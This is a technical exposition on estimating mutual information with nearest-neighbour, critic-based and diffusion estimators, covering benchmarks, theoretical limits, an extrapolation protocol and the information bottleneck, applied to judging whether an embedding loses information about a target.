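Diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, learn to remove noise. At each noise level t, a network estimates the score, which is the direction in which the density of the noisy data rises fastest. MINDE, an estimator from 2024, learns two scores for X, one with knowledge of y and one without it. If y says nothing about x, they are the same. Otherwise the mutual information is approximately the accumulated squared difference between them:

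I(X;Y) ≈ ∫ (g(t)²/2) · E‖s(x_t | y) − s(x_t)‖² dt

where x_t is x with noise of level t, s is the score and g(t) is the rate at which noise enters. This version is called MINDE-C, for "conditional". MINDE-J learns the scores of X and Y jointly.

The estimate is not capped at ln N, but the networks have to learn the full distribution of X, including details unrelated to Y. Training also has to start at a small positive noise level, and even slight noise can destroy a lot of information when X and Y are nearly identical.

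### A network that outputs the answer

In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) estimate mutual information with a trained neural network instead of a formula. They trained it on 625,000 artificial data sets whose mutual information they knew. The network reads a whole data set and outputs an estimate of its mutual information. A second version outputs quantiles, which give an interval. The data sets had 10 to 500 pairs, 2 to 32 dimensions and mutual information from 0 to 40.

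With 300 to 500 pairs, the network's mean squared error was 0.28 on the kinds of distribution it had seen in training, compared with 27 for KSG. On unseen kinds, its mean squared error was 8.8, compared with 43 for KSG. Its typical error on these was still about 3, mostly from data sets with high mutual information. The network's quantile intervals were well calibrated for familiar distributions and somewhat less so for new ones.

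MIST has a drawback for testing embeddings. Processing X should never raise the estimate of its information about Y, but Gritsai and colleagues found that their network's estimates do not reliably follow this rule. The gap between its estimates for X and Z could therefore have nothing to do with the embedding. Most embeddings also have far more than 32 dimensions.

### A benchmark with known answers

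The true mutual information is known for few real data sets, so researchers have mostly tested estimators on Gaussian data. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) built harder tests in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*.

The first starts with a simple distribution whose mutual information has an exact formula, then recodes each variable with a one-to-one map. The maps are trained flows that bend the data into circles, crescents or an S-shaped sheet. The mutual information stays the same, but the data look much more complicated.

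The second uses real images. It draws a digit at random and picks two different pictures of it. If either picture is enough to identify the digit, and the pictures have nothing else in common, their mutual information is exactly ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats. A continuous version draws two related brightness levels and adjusts a picture to each.

The next table gives average mutual information estimates for correlated Gaussian data with 100,000 sample pairs. X and Y have the same number of coordinates, and each matched pair of coordinates has 2 nats of mutual information.

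| Coordinates | True value (nats) | KSG | MINE | InfoNCE | MINDE-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 1.80 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 8 | 7.38 | 6.66 | 5.95 | 7.81 |
| 16 | 32 | 8.14 | 9.81 | 6.24 | 31.00 |
| 64 | 128 | 4.95 | 9.51 | 6.24 | 99.58 |

KSG is the most accurate estimator with one coordinate, but its estimate is lower for 64 coordinates than for four, although the true value is 16 times as high. InfoNCE's estimate levels off at 6.24 nats, the maximum for a batch of 512. Only the diffusion model, MINDE-C, keeps rising with the true value, but this advantage depends on the shape of the data's distribution. When Foresti and colleagues recoded each coordinate to be uniform instead of bell-shaped, which leaves the mutual information unchanged, MINDE-C's estimate for 64 coordinates fell from about 100 nats to 50.

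With fewer samples the order reverses. These are the estimates for four coordinates, where the true value is 8 nats.

| Pairs | KSG | MINE | InfoNCE | MINDE-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.35 | 6.22 | 5.09 | 360.22 |
| 1,000 | 5.16 | 6.71 | 5.80 | 28.90 |
| 10,000 | 6.55 | 6.76 | 5.94 | 8.12 |

The critics and KSG underestimate mutual information, while the diffusion model greatly overestimates it until it has thousands of pairs. An underestimate is better for a tester who wants to avoid claiming information that is not there.

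The next table shows the average errors on images, in nats. The CIFAR-10 rows use embeddings from an image classifier instead of pixels.

| Data | True value | KSG | MINE | InfoNCE | MINDE-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw digits, same class | 2.3 | Too slow | 0.40 | Too slow | 0.51 |
| Raw digits, related brightness | 5 | Too slow | 2.30 | Too slow | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 embedding, 16 numbers | 2.3 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
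| CIFAR-10 embedding, 512 numbers | 2.3 | Too slow | 0.02 | 0.03 | Failed |

The critics failed completely on raw CIFAR-10 pixels. Foresti and colleagues conclude that the best family of estimators depends on the data. Nearest-neighbour methods are best for a few dimensions and small samples, diffusion models for high dimensions with high mutual information and plenty of data, and critics for good embeddings. They recommend compressing the data before estimating, even with neural methods.

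That advice needs care here because the compression itself is being tested. The near-perfect scores on embeddings also come from an easy case, where the only shared information is the class and the embedding comes from a network trained to recognise it. An ordinary classifier would do well there too.

The results on the bent data sets are more worrying for a tester. On the S-shaped sheet, where the true mutual information was 1 nat, InfoNCE had an average error of 0.56, and MINE and KSG were off by about 0.27. On plain bell-curve data with the same mutual information, the errors were 0.02 or less. An embedding also recodes the input, often into a smoother form. If an estimator gives 0.5 nats for the raw input and 0.9 for the embedding, the data processing inequality implies that at least one estimate is wrong. The reverse result doesn't violate the inequality, so the tester may report a loss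 when only the shape of the data has changed.

Foresti and colleagues also identify causes of error that changing the network cannot remove. When two jointly Gaussian variables have 6.56 nats of mutual information, their correlation is within a millionth of 1, so rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic already matter. In another test, a channel mostly transmits one uninformative symbol and occasionally a very informative one. The estimate then depends on how many of the rare informative symbols the sample contains, and every estimator gave large errors.

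### A protocol that can report failure

The tester cannot tell from a single estimate which of these situations applies. Abdelaleem and colleagues propose a seven-step procedure for critic-based estimators. It ends with either an interval or a statement that the estimate is unreliable.

1. Choose the estimator. Start with InfoNCE, which varies least from run to run. If it levels off near the logarithm of the batch size, enlarge the batch or switch to SMILE. If the two disagree substantially, use the version of SMILE with noisy codes described below.
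2. Match the critic to the data, for example a convolutional network for images or a transformer for text.
3. Split the data at random into γ equal parts that do not overlap, for γ = 1, 2, …, 10. Train a separate critic on each part, and stop where its estimate on test data peaks.
4. For each γ, calculate the mean and standard deviation of the estimates.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with a larger critic, measured by the length of the codes that it compares, until the estimate stops rising. (The length at which this happens also indicates how many dimensions X and Y share.)
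6. Plot the estimates against γ. If they lie on a straight line, extend it to γ = 0.
7. Report the value at γ = 0 with its prediction interval. If the line is not straight, report that the estimation failed.

In step 3, Abdelaleem and colleagues stop training when the estimate on test data peaks, but unusually they report the estimate on the *training* data at that moment. The training estimate keeps rising past the true value as training continues, with no visible sign of when to stop. The test estimate rises, peaks and then collapses as the critic starts to memorise pairs. They argue that the test estimate is too low on average if the critic is close to the best one, and in their experiments the training estimate was closer to the truth.

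InfoNCE on held-out pairs is, on average, a lower bound on mutual information, while the training estimate is neither a lower nor an upper bound. A tester who needs to show that an embedding keeps at least a certain amount of information should therefore also report the held-out value.

Step 6 works because splitting the data into γ parts leaves N/γ pairs in each, and the bias of a well-behaved estimator is roughly proportional to one over the number of pairs, and therefore to γ. For example, if the estimate is 3.6 bits on the full data and averages 3.2 bits on the halves and 2.8 on the thirds, it falls by 0.4 bits each time γ increases by 1. Extending this line back to γ = 0, which corresponds to infinite data, gives 4.0 bits. The fit weights each part by 1/γ so that the ten parts at γ = 10 together count no more than the full data.

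To check that the line is straight, the tester fits a curve a₂γ² + a₁γ + a₀. If |a₂/a₁| is above 0.1, the tester drops the largest γ and fits again. If this continues until only values of γ up to about 5 remain, the procedure returns "estimation unreliable". Abdelaleem and colleagues advise against the bootstrap here, because resampling itself biases estimates of mutual information.

The noisy codes in step 1 are for high values. Each critic network turns its input into a random code C_X or C_Y, and training minimises

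penalty(C_X) + penalty(C_Y) − β · I(C_X; C_Y)

The penalties grow as the codes become more precise, so the critic cannot use very precise codes to memorise individual pairs. With β = 512, the information term still dominates.

### How well the protocol works

For the main test, two fixed random networks generated X and Y, each with 500 dimensions, from ten pairs of hidden variables that shared 4 bits of information. The protocol estimated 4.1 ± 0.2 bits from only 256 samples. On the same data, the KSG estimator gave between 1 and 2.8 bits, and its extrapolated estimates did not approach the right answer even with 16,384 samples. At that sample size, the MINDE-C estimator gave 131 bits and MINDE-J gave 412.

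The same protocol on 16,384 samples gave 3.7 ± 0.1 bits. This estimate is further from the true value than the one from 256 samples, and its interval excludes the true value. The interval measures scatter around the fitted line, so a bias that is the same at every γ does not widen it.

When the true mutual information was 8 bits, InfoNCE's estimate stayed near its ceiling of 7 bits, and SMILE's overestimate grew with the sample size. With noisy codes, SMILE's estimate stayed close to 8 bits from a few hundred samples on.

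This success depended on having only ten hidden dimensions. When Abdelaleem and colleagues spread the same 4 bits over 100 hidden pairs, a critic with long enough codes recovered only part of the information, even with about 100,000 samples. With 500 hidden pairs, the estimate stayed far below 4 bits because each pair had a correlation of about 0.11, too weak to pick out. In a simplified bell-curve model, the number of samples needed to detect any information grows roughly as the square of the number of hidden dimensions divided by the information.

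They also ran the protocol on 40 standard data sets with up to 50 dimensions and known answers, where it usually matched or beat plain InfoNCE. In one failure, on a spiral-shaped distribution with three coordinates in each variable, the protocol gave 0.69 ± 0.04 nats when the true value was 1.02, although the line passed the straightness check. The critic was too narrow, and widening its layers from 16 to 256 units raised the estimate to 0.99 ± 0.05. Step 5 would not have revealed this problem, because it lengthens the codes of a separable critic, and these tests used a joint critic without such codes. A tester should therefore widen the layers as well.

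The f-DIME estimator showed a similar weakness. With 256 samples, it gave 1.14 ± 0.15 bits instead of the correct 4 bits, but the curve still passed the formal test for straightness. Only the plot showed that the fitted line ran above all the points at large γ, so Abdelaleem and colleagues added a check of the residuals.

A more realistic test paired pictures of handwritten digits. X was a rotated and rescaled digit, and Y was a different picture of the same digit overlaid with a noise pattern. The two pictures share only the identity of the digit, so the true mutual information is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. With 16,384 pairs, the protocol gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits. A kink in the curve indicated that the estimate would be too low with fewer than about 4,000 pairs. A single training run took about 20 seconds on a graphics processor, so the whole procedure takes little compute.

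An error of 0.19 bits is good for two 784-pixel images but poor for measuring how much information an embedding has lost. If the estimates for X and Z have independent errors of ±0.12 bits each, their difference has an error of about ±0.17 bits, which is as large as the loss of embedding A in the four-input example.

The last experiments used pairs of distorted photographs of the same class, from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With a critic trained from scratch, the estimates were still rising at about 100,000 pairs. With a critic on top of a frozen, pretrained image network, they levelled off quickly, at about 3 bits for CIFAR-10 and 4 bits for CIFAR-100. If the classes were perfectly distinct, the values would be 3.32 and 6.64 bits.

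These plateaus measure the information that the frozen network's embedding retains, which by the data processing inequality is a lower bound on the information in the images. Abdelaleem and colleagues instead treat them as the most that anyone could extract from the images, and attribute the low value for CIFAR-100 to the similarity of many of its classes. The from-scratch estimates do approach the same values, but the frozen network's estimate would have levelled off in the same way if the network had discarded a detail that separates maples from oaks.

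### What to run in three common cases

When the task has only a few classes, a classifier and the paired comparison are enough. A critic adds nothing, except perhaps a check that the classifier is not badly trained.

When Y is **one or a few continuous numbers**, such as blood pressure and heart rate, KSG with a small k is suitable if the embedding has at most about four coordinates. In the benchmark, k = 1 gave the smallest errors. Repeating the estimate on halves, thirds and smaller parts of the data shows whether it drifts with sample size. If the embedding has hundreds of coordinates, KSG will miss most of the information, so the paired comparison is a better choice, with predictors that output a density for Y.

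**For a target with many dimensions**, such as an image, a text or a stretch of a recording, the recommended estimator is InfoNCE with a separable critic on top of pretrained networks. The seven steps apply, with wider layers as an extra check. A batch of 512 allows estimates up to 9 bits. Above that, the recommended estimator is SMILE with noisy codes. MINDE-C is worth running as a second check only with about 100,000 pairs.

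The gap in this third case can be estimated by training two critics, one that reads the embedding and one that reads both the embedding and the input. Both are scored on the same held-out batches, and the estimate is the average difference between their scores. As in the paired comparison with classifiers, this estimate can be wrong because the two critics can fall short of the true information by different amounts. If a pretrained network also compresses Y, the measured gap covers only the features of Y that the network keeps, so apart from estimation error it cannot exceed the true gap.

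Before relying on any of these estimates, the tester can check the procedure on data where the answer is known, following Foresti and colleagues. This means pairing the tester's own images by class, so that the shared information is known, and running the complete procedure on as many images as the real test will use. If it returns 2.6 bits when the true value is 3.3, the real estimate is probably off by at least 0.7 bits.

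## What finite data cannot show

Some limits remain however good the estimator is. When X and Y share many bits, no method can guarantee an estimate close to the true value. When an embedding loses very little information, the estimation errors can be much larger than the amount lost. If the target has ten classes, the first problem does not arise, because I(X;Y) is at most 3.32 bits, but the second affects almost every test.

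### A guaranteed lower bound stays small

A lower bound on mutual information can be calculated from N pairs (x, y) so that it holds with 99 per cent probability whatever the distribution. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that if N is at least 50, any such bound is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats in at least 96 per cent of samples. This limit is 23.4 nats (about 34 bits) for 10,000 pairs and only 32.6 nats for a million.

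Suppose that X and Y are always the same photograph, drawn at random from a fixed collection, so that their mutual information is the entropy of the draw. With 10 billion equally likely photographs, the entropy is 23.0 nats, and a sample of 10,000 contains no repeats 99.5 per cent of the time. With 10¹⁰⁰ photographs, the entropy is 230 nats, and the sample again contains no repeats. Because the two samples look alike, a method that must not overstate the information in the smaller collection can almost never report more than 23 nats for the larger one.

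A related theorem has a shorter proof. Mutual information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q) between the distribution P of genuine pairs and the distribution Q of mismatched pairs. Suppose that the tester even knows P exactly and has to learn about Q from N samples. McAllester and Stratos show that a lower bound on D(P‖Q) that holds with probability 1 − δ for every distribution is then almost never above ln N:

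1. Mix a rare component into Q to get Q′ = (1 − 1/N)·Q + (1/N)·P.
2. Q′ gives every pair at least 1/N of its probability under P, so P/Q′ is at most N everywhere. The divergence D(P‖Q′) is the average of ln(P/Q′), so it is at most ln N.
3. To draw from Q′, toss a coin for each item that lands heads with probability 1/N, and draw from P on heads and from Q on tails. All N coins land tails with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is at least ¼. The sample is then an ordinary sample from Q.
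4. The guarantee also covers Q′, so at most a share δ of samples from Q′ give a bound above ln N. Since at least a quarter of those samples are samples from Q, at most a share 4δ of samples from Q can do so.

With δ at 1 per cent and N = 10,000, the bound is at most 9.2 nats in at least 96 per cent of samples, even if the true divergence is in the hundreds. The paper that introduced MINE claimed that a modest number of samples was enough. McAllester and Stratos traced this claim to an error in its proof, which did not account for how much exponentiating a score increases its range.

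### The InfoNCE ceiling and its alternatives

An InfoNCE estimate of mutual information cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 4.85 nats, or 7 bits, for a batch of 128. If an input and its embedding both carry well over 7 bits about a caption, both estimates can end up near 7 bits. The estimated gap is then near zero even if the embedding has lost much of the input's information about the caption.

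The ceiling also affects embeddings trained by maximising InfoNCE. With 128 candidates, about 14 independent yes-or-no features identify the right partner more than 99 per cent of the time, so learning a fifteenth would barely improve the training objective. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem for video, where recognising a few objects is enough to pick the right next frame out of a random batch. In its experiments on images built from known factors, networks trained this way learned incomplete representations. The paper also extends the ln N limit to the case where the tester has only samples from both P and Q.

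MINE and NWJ can go above ln N, but their estimates become erratic. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proved that this happens even with a perfect critic. Such a critic knows the ratio r = P/Q for every pair, but NWJ still has to average r over n mismatched pairs. The variance of r over mismatched pairs equals its average over genuine pairs minus 1, which is at least e^I − 1, where I is the mutual information in nats. The variance of the estimate is therefore at least

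(e^I − 1)/n

When the mutual information I is 8 bits, e^I is 256, and an estimate from a batch of 128 has a standard deviation of at least 1.4 nats, or 2 bits. At 16 bits, the standard deviation is at least 33 bits, about twice the information being estimated. MINE has the same lower bound when the batch size n is large.

McAllester and Stratos compared these estimators on bell-curve data with 128 coordinates in each variable and batches of 128. They tuned each estimator to come as close as possible to the true value, which a tester with real data cannot do. The estimates are in nats.

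| True value | InfoNCE | MINE | NWJ | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.73 | 2.57 | 1.99 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 4.82 | 9.38 | 9.25 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 4.85 | 34.56 | 50.46 | 104.18 |

### What the theorems leave open

The last column shows that the theorems limit guarantees, not estimates. The difference-of-entropies estimator trains one model to predict X alone and another to predict X from Y, then subtracts the second log-loss from the first. Its estimates have no ceiling, but they can be too high or too low, as with the other density models. The models in this experiment also had shapes that matched or nearly matched the bell-curve data.

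On real text, the same estimator gave 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for English sentences and their German translations. When McAllester and Stratos shuffled the pairs to make the true value zero, it gave −2.4 and −2.6 bits. These errors are small compared with 120 bits, but about 250 times as large as a gap of 0.01 bits.

One can also get a guarantee by assuming something about the distribution. Li (2026), in *Mutual Information Estimation via Triangular Transport Maps*, fits a density model for Y and another for Y given X on N training pairs, then averages the logarithm of their ratio over M fresh pairs. Li assumes that the data lie in a unit cube and that the density of Y given X is smooth and stays between two positive constants, c and B. The mean squared error then shrinks at least as fast as

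1/M + N^(−4α/(2α + d))

up to constant factors, where d is the number of coordinates in X and Y together and α is roughly the number of derivatives that the density has.

These assumptions are demanding for an embedding. The theorem needs α to be above d/2, so pairing a 512-number embedding with a single blood pressure reading requires a density with more than 256 derivatives. Bounding the density between c and B also caps the mutual information at ln(B/c). In Li's experiments the density runs from 0.4 to 1.6, which limits the information to 1.4 nats regardless of the data.

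Foresti and colleagues found a similar tradeoff for the diffusion estimator MINDE-C. If the score its network learns changes gradually, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of coordinates in X. But the score becomes steeper as the mutual information I grows. For two correlated Gaussian variables, its steepness is about e^(2I), or 22,000 at 5 nats.

Another way around this limit is to replace mutual information with a different measure. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) extends the theorem to f-mutual information, a family of measures that compare genuine and mismatched pairs using functions other than the logarithm. The limit depends on the largest value the measure can take when there are only M possible outcomes. For ordinary mutual information that is ln M, which is small compared with the values it can reach. For total variation it is 1 − 1/M, almost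 the maximum of 1, so the limit hardly matters. But total variation has no chain rule, so subtracting the value for Z from the value for X does not give what X adds to Z.

### Subtracting two large numbers

Suppose the input has 3.00 bits of information about the target and the embedding has 2.99, a gap of 0.01 bits. Suppose also that each estimate can be off by up to 0.20 bits, which would be a good result for most of the estimators in the last section.

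| Missed from the input | Missed from the embedding | Estimate for the input | Estimate for the embedding | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.80 | 2.79 | 0.01 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 2.80 | 2.94 | −0.14 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 2.95 | 2.79 | 0.16 |

The subtraction works only if the two errors are nearly equal. The case in the second row is the most likely in practice, because networks usually extract information more easily from a good embedding than from raw pixels. This case would hide a real loss of up to 0.15 bits. More data reduces the random scatter in both estimates but does not make the two errors equal.

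The errors sometimes cancel. *Non-uniform state space reconstruction and coupling detection* (2010) measures how much one time series adds to another as the difference between two estimates. It notes that this difference has less bias if both estimates err in the same direction, and supports this with a small simulation. For estimators that model densities, Li's work shows that the expected error of one estimate is the excess log-loss of the model for Y alone minus that of the model for Y given X, so the errors cancel exactly when the two excesses are equal. In Li's example, with one coordinate each, the first excess shrinks as N^(−4/5) and the second as N^(−2/3). A thousand times as much data divides them by about 250 and 100, so if they cancel at one sample size, they won't at another.

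The same identity shows that a tester can remove part of the error by using the same model for Y alone in both estimates. That model's excess then cancels in the difference, leaving e₁ − e₂, the error of the paired comparison. Estimates from two separately trained critics have no shared term that cancels this way.

Estimating I(X;Y|Z) directly is usually better than subtracting two estimates, because the quantity is small, so a proportional error in it is small too. Suppose the input X carries 3.00 bits about Y and the embedding Z carries 2.99, a true difference of 0.01 bits. If an estimator recovers 90 per cent of the first and 97 per cent of the second, the estimated difference is 2.70 − 2.90 = −0.20 bits. If the tester instead warm-starts the input's predictor from the embedding's, and the learned correction finds 90 per cent of what X adds, the estimate is 0.009 bits.

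Direct estimates have biases too. *Nearest-Neighbours Estimators for Conditional Mutual Information* (2024) describes an estimator that gives a positive value even when the true value is zero because X affects Y only through Z. To correct this, the estimator subtracts the value expected under conditional independence. It then picks the neighbourhood size with the highest corrected estimate, which pushes small values up again. In a test for sufficiency, this upward bias would look like lost information.

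Another direct method trains a generator to produce artificial values of Y from Z, then trains a classifier to tell real triples (x, y, z) from artificial ones. *CCMI* (2019) points out that an imperfect generator adds bias. One can correct for this by measuring how far the artificial pairs (y, z) are from the real ones and subtracting that, but the estimate is then a difference again. In the experiments of *C-MI-GAN* (2020), a direct estimator and one based on subtraction did equally well. A direct estimate helps to the extent that the two predictors share their errors, so a tester who trains two unrelated networks gains little from it.

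### Too few cases

Undersampling is a source of bias that one can calculate. The plug-in estimator for discrete variables counts how often each combination of x and y occurs and puts the frequencies into the formula for mutual information. If X has r values, Y has s values and there are n cases, the result is too high on average by about

(r − 1)(s − 1)/(2n) nats

*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) derives the bias of estimated mutual information from the bias of entropy. Chance makes a sample look more uneven than the population, so the sample's entropy is too low on average, by about (number of outcomes − 1)/(2n), where n is the sample size. Mutual information is the entropy of X plus that of Y minus that of the pair. If X has r outcomes and Y has s, its bias is therefore about [−(r − 1) − (s − 1) + (rs − 1)]/(2n), which simplifies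 to (r − 1)(s − 1)/(2n).

Suppose a tester has 100,000 cases and ten classes, sorts the inputs into 1,000 cells, and compares them with an embedding that has 100 codes. The estimate of the input's information about the class is too high by 0.065 bits, and the estimate for the embedding is too high by 0.006, so a sufficient embedding seems to lose 0.058 bits. Subtracting the bias given by the formula from each estimate removes most of this error, because there are about ten cases for every combination of cell and class.

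The correction fails when most values occur only once. If no two photographs in the data are identical, the plug-in estimate of I(X;Y) is H(Y), as it is for soft labels made from one label per item. A continuous embedding has no repeated codes either, so its estimate is also H(Y). The plug-in gap is therefore zero for every such embedding, including one of random numbers.

Abdelaleem and colleagues cite a 2003 result by Liam Paninski that no estimator of mutual information is unbiased for every distribution. This is because the average of any estimator over all samples of size n is a polynomial in the outcome probabilities, while mutual information contains logarithms and is not a polynomial.

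The rule that the samples needed for detection grow as the square of the number of hidden dimensions comes from a linear model by Abdelaleem and colleagues, where K independent pairs of bell-curve variables share I nats in total. Each pair has I/K nats, which corresponds to a correlation of about √(2I/K). Unrelated variables also show correlations by chance, and the strongest ones among K dimensions and N samples are of the order of √(K/N). The real correlations stand out only if they are larger, so

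N ≳ K²/I

Ten times as many dimensions require a hundred times as many samples for the same amount of information. For a gap of 0.01 bits (0.007 nats), this rule suggests about 14,000 cases if the lost information is spread over ten pairs of dimensions, and 1.4 million if it is spread over a hundred. These figures are rough because the rule leaves out constant factors and assumes a linear model.

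The rule gives the amount of data needed to detect a dependence, and measuring its size takes more. For the noisy digit pictures in the last section, about 500 pairs were enough for detection, but a reliable estimate needed several thousand. K is the number of hidden dimensions that carry the dependence, not the number of pixels. In Abdelaleem and colleagues' experiments with nonlinear data, the estimates began to rise near the threshold calculated from the hidden dimensions, well before the threshold calculated from all 500 visible ones. The rule leaves out the data needed to learn which hidden dimensions matter, so it can underestimate how much is required.

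### Consistency checks

Mutual information obeys certain rules even when its true value is unknown, so a tester can check whether an estimator follows them. Song and Ermon proposed three such checks and ran them on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. X was a picture and Y was the same picture with only its top rows visible.

- Independence: the estimate should be zero when Y shows no rows, and it should not fall as more rows appear.
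- Data processing: adding a copy of Y with three more rows hidden should leave the estimate unchanged, because the copy has nothing new.
- Additivity: two independent pictures, each with its own top rows, should give twice the estimate for one.

The estimators were InfoNCE, MINE, SMILE (which Song and Ermon introduced in the same paper) and a difference of entropies based on variational autoencoders, a type of generative network.

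| Estimator | Independence | Data processing | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| SMILE | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| MINE | Passed | Failed on digits | Failed |
| Difference of entropies | Failed | Failed on CIFAR-10 | Passed |

The critics passed the additivity check only when few rows were visible. With many rows, two pictures gave about the same estimate as one. Song and Ermon suggest that the training objective may have saturated. The generative method instead did badly when there was little information to measure, as is the case when testing for a small gap.

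Passing all three checks does not prove that an estimator is accurate, because one that always returned half of the true value would pass them too. The checks still help determine how small a gap a procedure can measure. For example, the tester can estimate the information in Z, then in Z together with a copy of half of its coordinates. The copy adds no information, so the two estimates should agree. If they differ by 0.05 bits, the procedure cannot measure a gap of 0.01 bits.

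### Using one embedding to judge another

*MINDE* (2023) reports that its diffusion estimators did well on all three checks for handwritten digits. However, the estimators ran on codes from autoencoders trained to compress the pictures. Gritsai and colleagues also reduced the pictures to their principal components before running the same checks on MIST. Such checks test the estimator on the compressed pictures, so they cannot show what the compression removed.

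Estimates of mutual information for raw images and long texts nearly always depend on an embedding. A separable critic encodes x as g(x) before comparing it with y, so its lower bound cannot exceed the information g(X) carries about Y, apart from sampling error. When critics failed on the raw pixels of CIFAR-10 but succeeded on the output of a trained classifier, the classifier provided a g that the critics could not learn on their own.

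An estimate of I(X;Y) relies on an embedding g(X), so a tester who subtracts I(Z;Y) from it is comparing Z with another embedding. If both omit the same detail, the estimated gap is zero, even if the task needs that detail. To rule this out, the tester would have to show that g(X) is sufficient, which requires knowing I(X;Y), the quantity being estimated. A larger network or a longer training run gives a better embedding, but the tester would still have to show that the new one is sufficient.

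The test needs an upper limit on I(X;Y), and therefore a lower limit on H(Y|X). This is difficult because it requires proving that no model, however powerful, could predict Y from X with an average log-loss below that limit. McAllester and Stratos remark that nobody can rule out a future model that greatly reduces log-loss. Shah and Peters's theorem that no conditional independence test works for every distribution reflects the same difficulty. Repeated labels and simulations avoid this difficulty because neither relies on a model that reads X.

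## Judging whether the embedding is as small as it could be

A copy of the input passes every test for lost information, because it has lost none. To show that an embedding improves on a copy, a tester also has to measure the embedding's size. Size can mean the number of dimensions, the length of the stored code, or the rate I(X;Z), the amount of information the embedding Z carries about the input X.

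The number of dimensions is the easiest measure of an embedding's size to look up. It affects how much a classifier has to calculate and how many labeled examples it needs, but it is a poor guide to how much information the embedding can hold. An embedding of 64 numbers at 32 bits each takes up 2,048 bits, twice as many as one of 1,024 numbers at 1 bit each. In principle, a single number with enough decimal places could encode an entire photograph.

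The storage an embedding needs depends on how one writes down its codes. In the four-input example, embedding B has three codes, so labels of equal length need 2 bits, the same as for X. But "middle" occurs half the time, so one can write it as 0 and write "top" and "bottom" as 10 and 11, which reduces the average length to 1.5 bits.

The rate does not depend on how anyone writes the codes:

I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X)

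If the program adds no random noise, the input determines the code, so H(Z|X) is zero and the rate equals the entropy of the codes. The rate is 2 bits for X, 1.5 for B and 1 for A. With noise, the rate and the entropy differ. If a program appended 100 random bits to every embedding, storage would grow by 100 bits but the rate would stay the same, because those bits reveal nothing about the input.

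For discrete inputs, the rate also gives a test of minimal sufficiency. Cvitkovic and Koliander discuss a theorem stating that a function of X is minimal sufficient exactly when it has the lowest rate among the functions that carry the most information about Y.

### The information bottleneck

*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) turned the trade-off between size and relevance into a mathematical problem. In speech, for example, the transcript has far lower entropy than the sound, so one can compress a recording enormously without losing any of the words. The existing theory of lossy compression required first choosing a distortion function, a rule for how bad each difference between the original and the copy is. That choice already decides which features matter, and nobody knows the correct rule for speech. Tishby and colleagues replaced the rule with a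 second variable, Y, which can be the transcript if the words matter, or the speaker's identity if the task is to recognise voices.

The information bottleneck problem is to keep a given amount of information about Y at the lowest possible rate. One solves it by choosing the embedding that minimises

I(X;Z) − β · I(Z;Y)

The trade-off parameter β is the number of bits of rate one will accept in exchange for one bit of information about Y. If β is zero, the best embedding gives every input the same code. As β grows, the best embedding becomes more detailed.

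Tishby and colleagues proved that the best embedding assigns codes with these probabilities:

P(z|x) = [P(z)/N(x)] · exp(−β · D[P(Y|x) ‖ P(Y|z)])

where N(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1 and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. An input therefore goes mostly to codes that are common and that lead to nearly the same forecast of Y as the input itself. The divergence acts as the distortion function, but it follows from the problem and nobody has to choose it.

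The formula is circular because the forecast P(Y|z) depends on which inputs receive the code z. Tishby and colleagues start from a guess and recalculate P(z|x), P(z) and P(Y|z) in turn until the values stop changing. The method requires the joint distribution of X and Y, which a tester rarely has for real images or texts.

The information bottleneck curve gives the most information about Y that any embedding can keep at each rate. The table gives the rate and the information about Y for the embeddings from the four-input example, and adds the grouping that the spam filter needed, which separates only x₁ from the rest.

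| Embedding | Groups | Rate (bits) | Information about Y (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | All four together | 0 | 0 |
| Spam filter | {x₁}, {x₂, x₃, x₄} | 0.811 | 0.228 |
| A | {x₁, x₂}, {x₃, x₄} | 1 | 0.189 |
| B | {x₁}, {x₂, x₃}, {x₄} | 1.5 | 0.357 |
| X | All four separate | 2 | 0.360 |

B uses half a bit less rate than X and loses only 0.004 bits of information about Y. X is better only when β is above about 138. B is the best grouping when β is between 5.3 and about 138, and the spam filter's grouping is best between 3.6 and 5.3. Below 3.6, it is best to keep nothing.

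A is not the best choice at any β, because the spam filter's grouping has a lower rate and more information about Y. A still makes fewer errors, 25 per cent against 27.5. This can happen because the bottleneck measures information about Y, not the number of correct guesses. A tester who cares only about errors should not use this curve to judge an embedding.

Randomized embeddings can do better still. Suppose a program tosses a weighted coin for each input, uses B 27 per cent of the time and the spam filter's grouping otherwise, and records which one it used. Its average rate is 1 bit, the same as A's, but it keeps 0.263 bits about Y. Mixing any two embeddings this way can reach any point on the straight line between them, so the curve is concave, meaning it never falls below such a line.

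### Tracing the trade-off for two classes

In *Pareto-optimal data compression for binary classification tasks*, Tegmark and Wu (2019) give a practical way to trace the trade-off between an embedding's entropy H(Z) and its information about Y for real data with two classes. They consider only embeddings without noise, and for each value of H(Z) they look for the grouping of inputs that keeps the most information about Y. The resulting curve is called the Pareto frontier.

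One method first trains a classifier and replaces each image with one number, W, the probability that the image belongs to class 1. If the probability is exact, W is sufficient. With n classes, n − 1 probabilities are enough. The method then divides the range of W into intervals and gives each interval a code.

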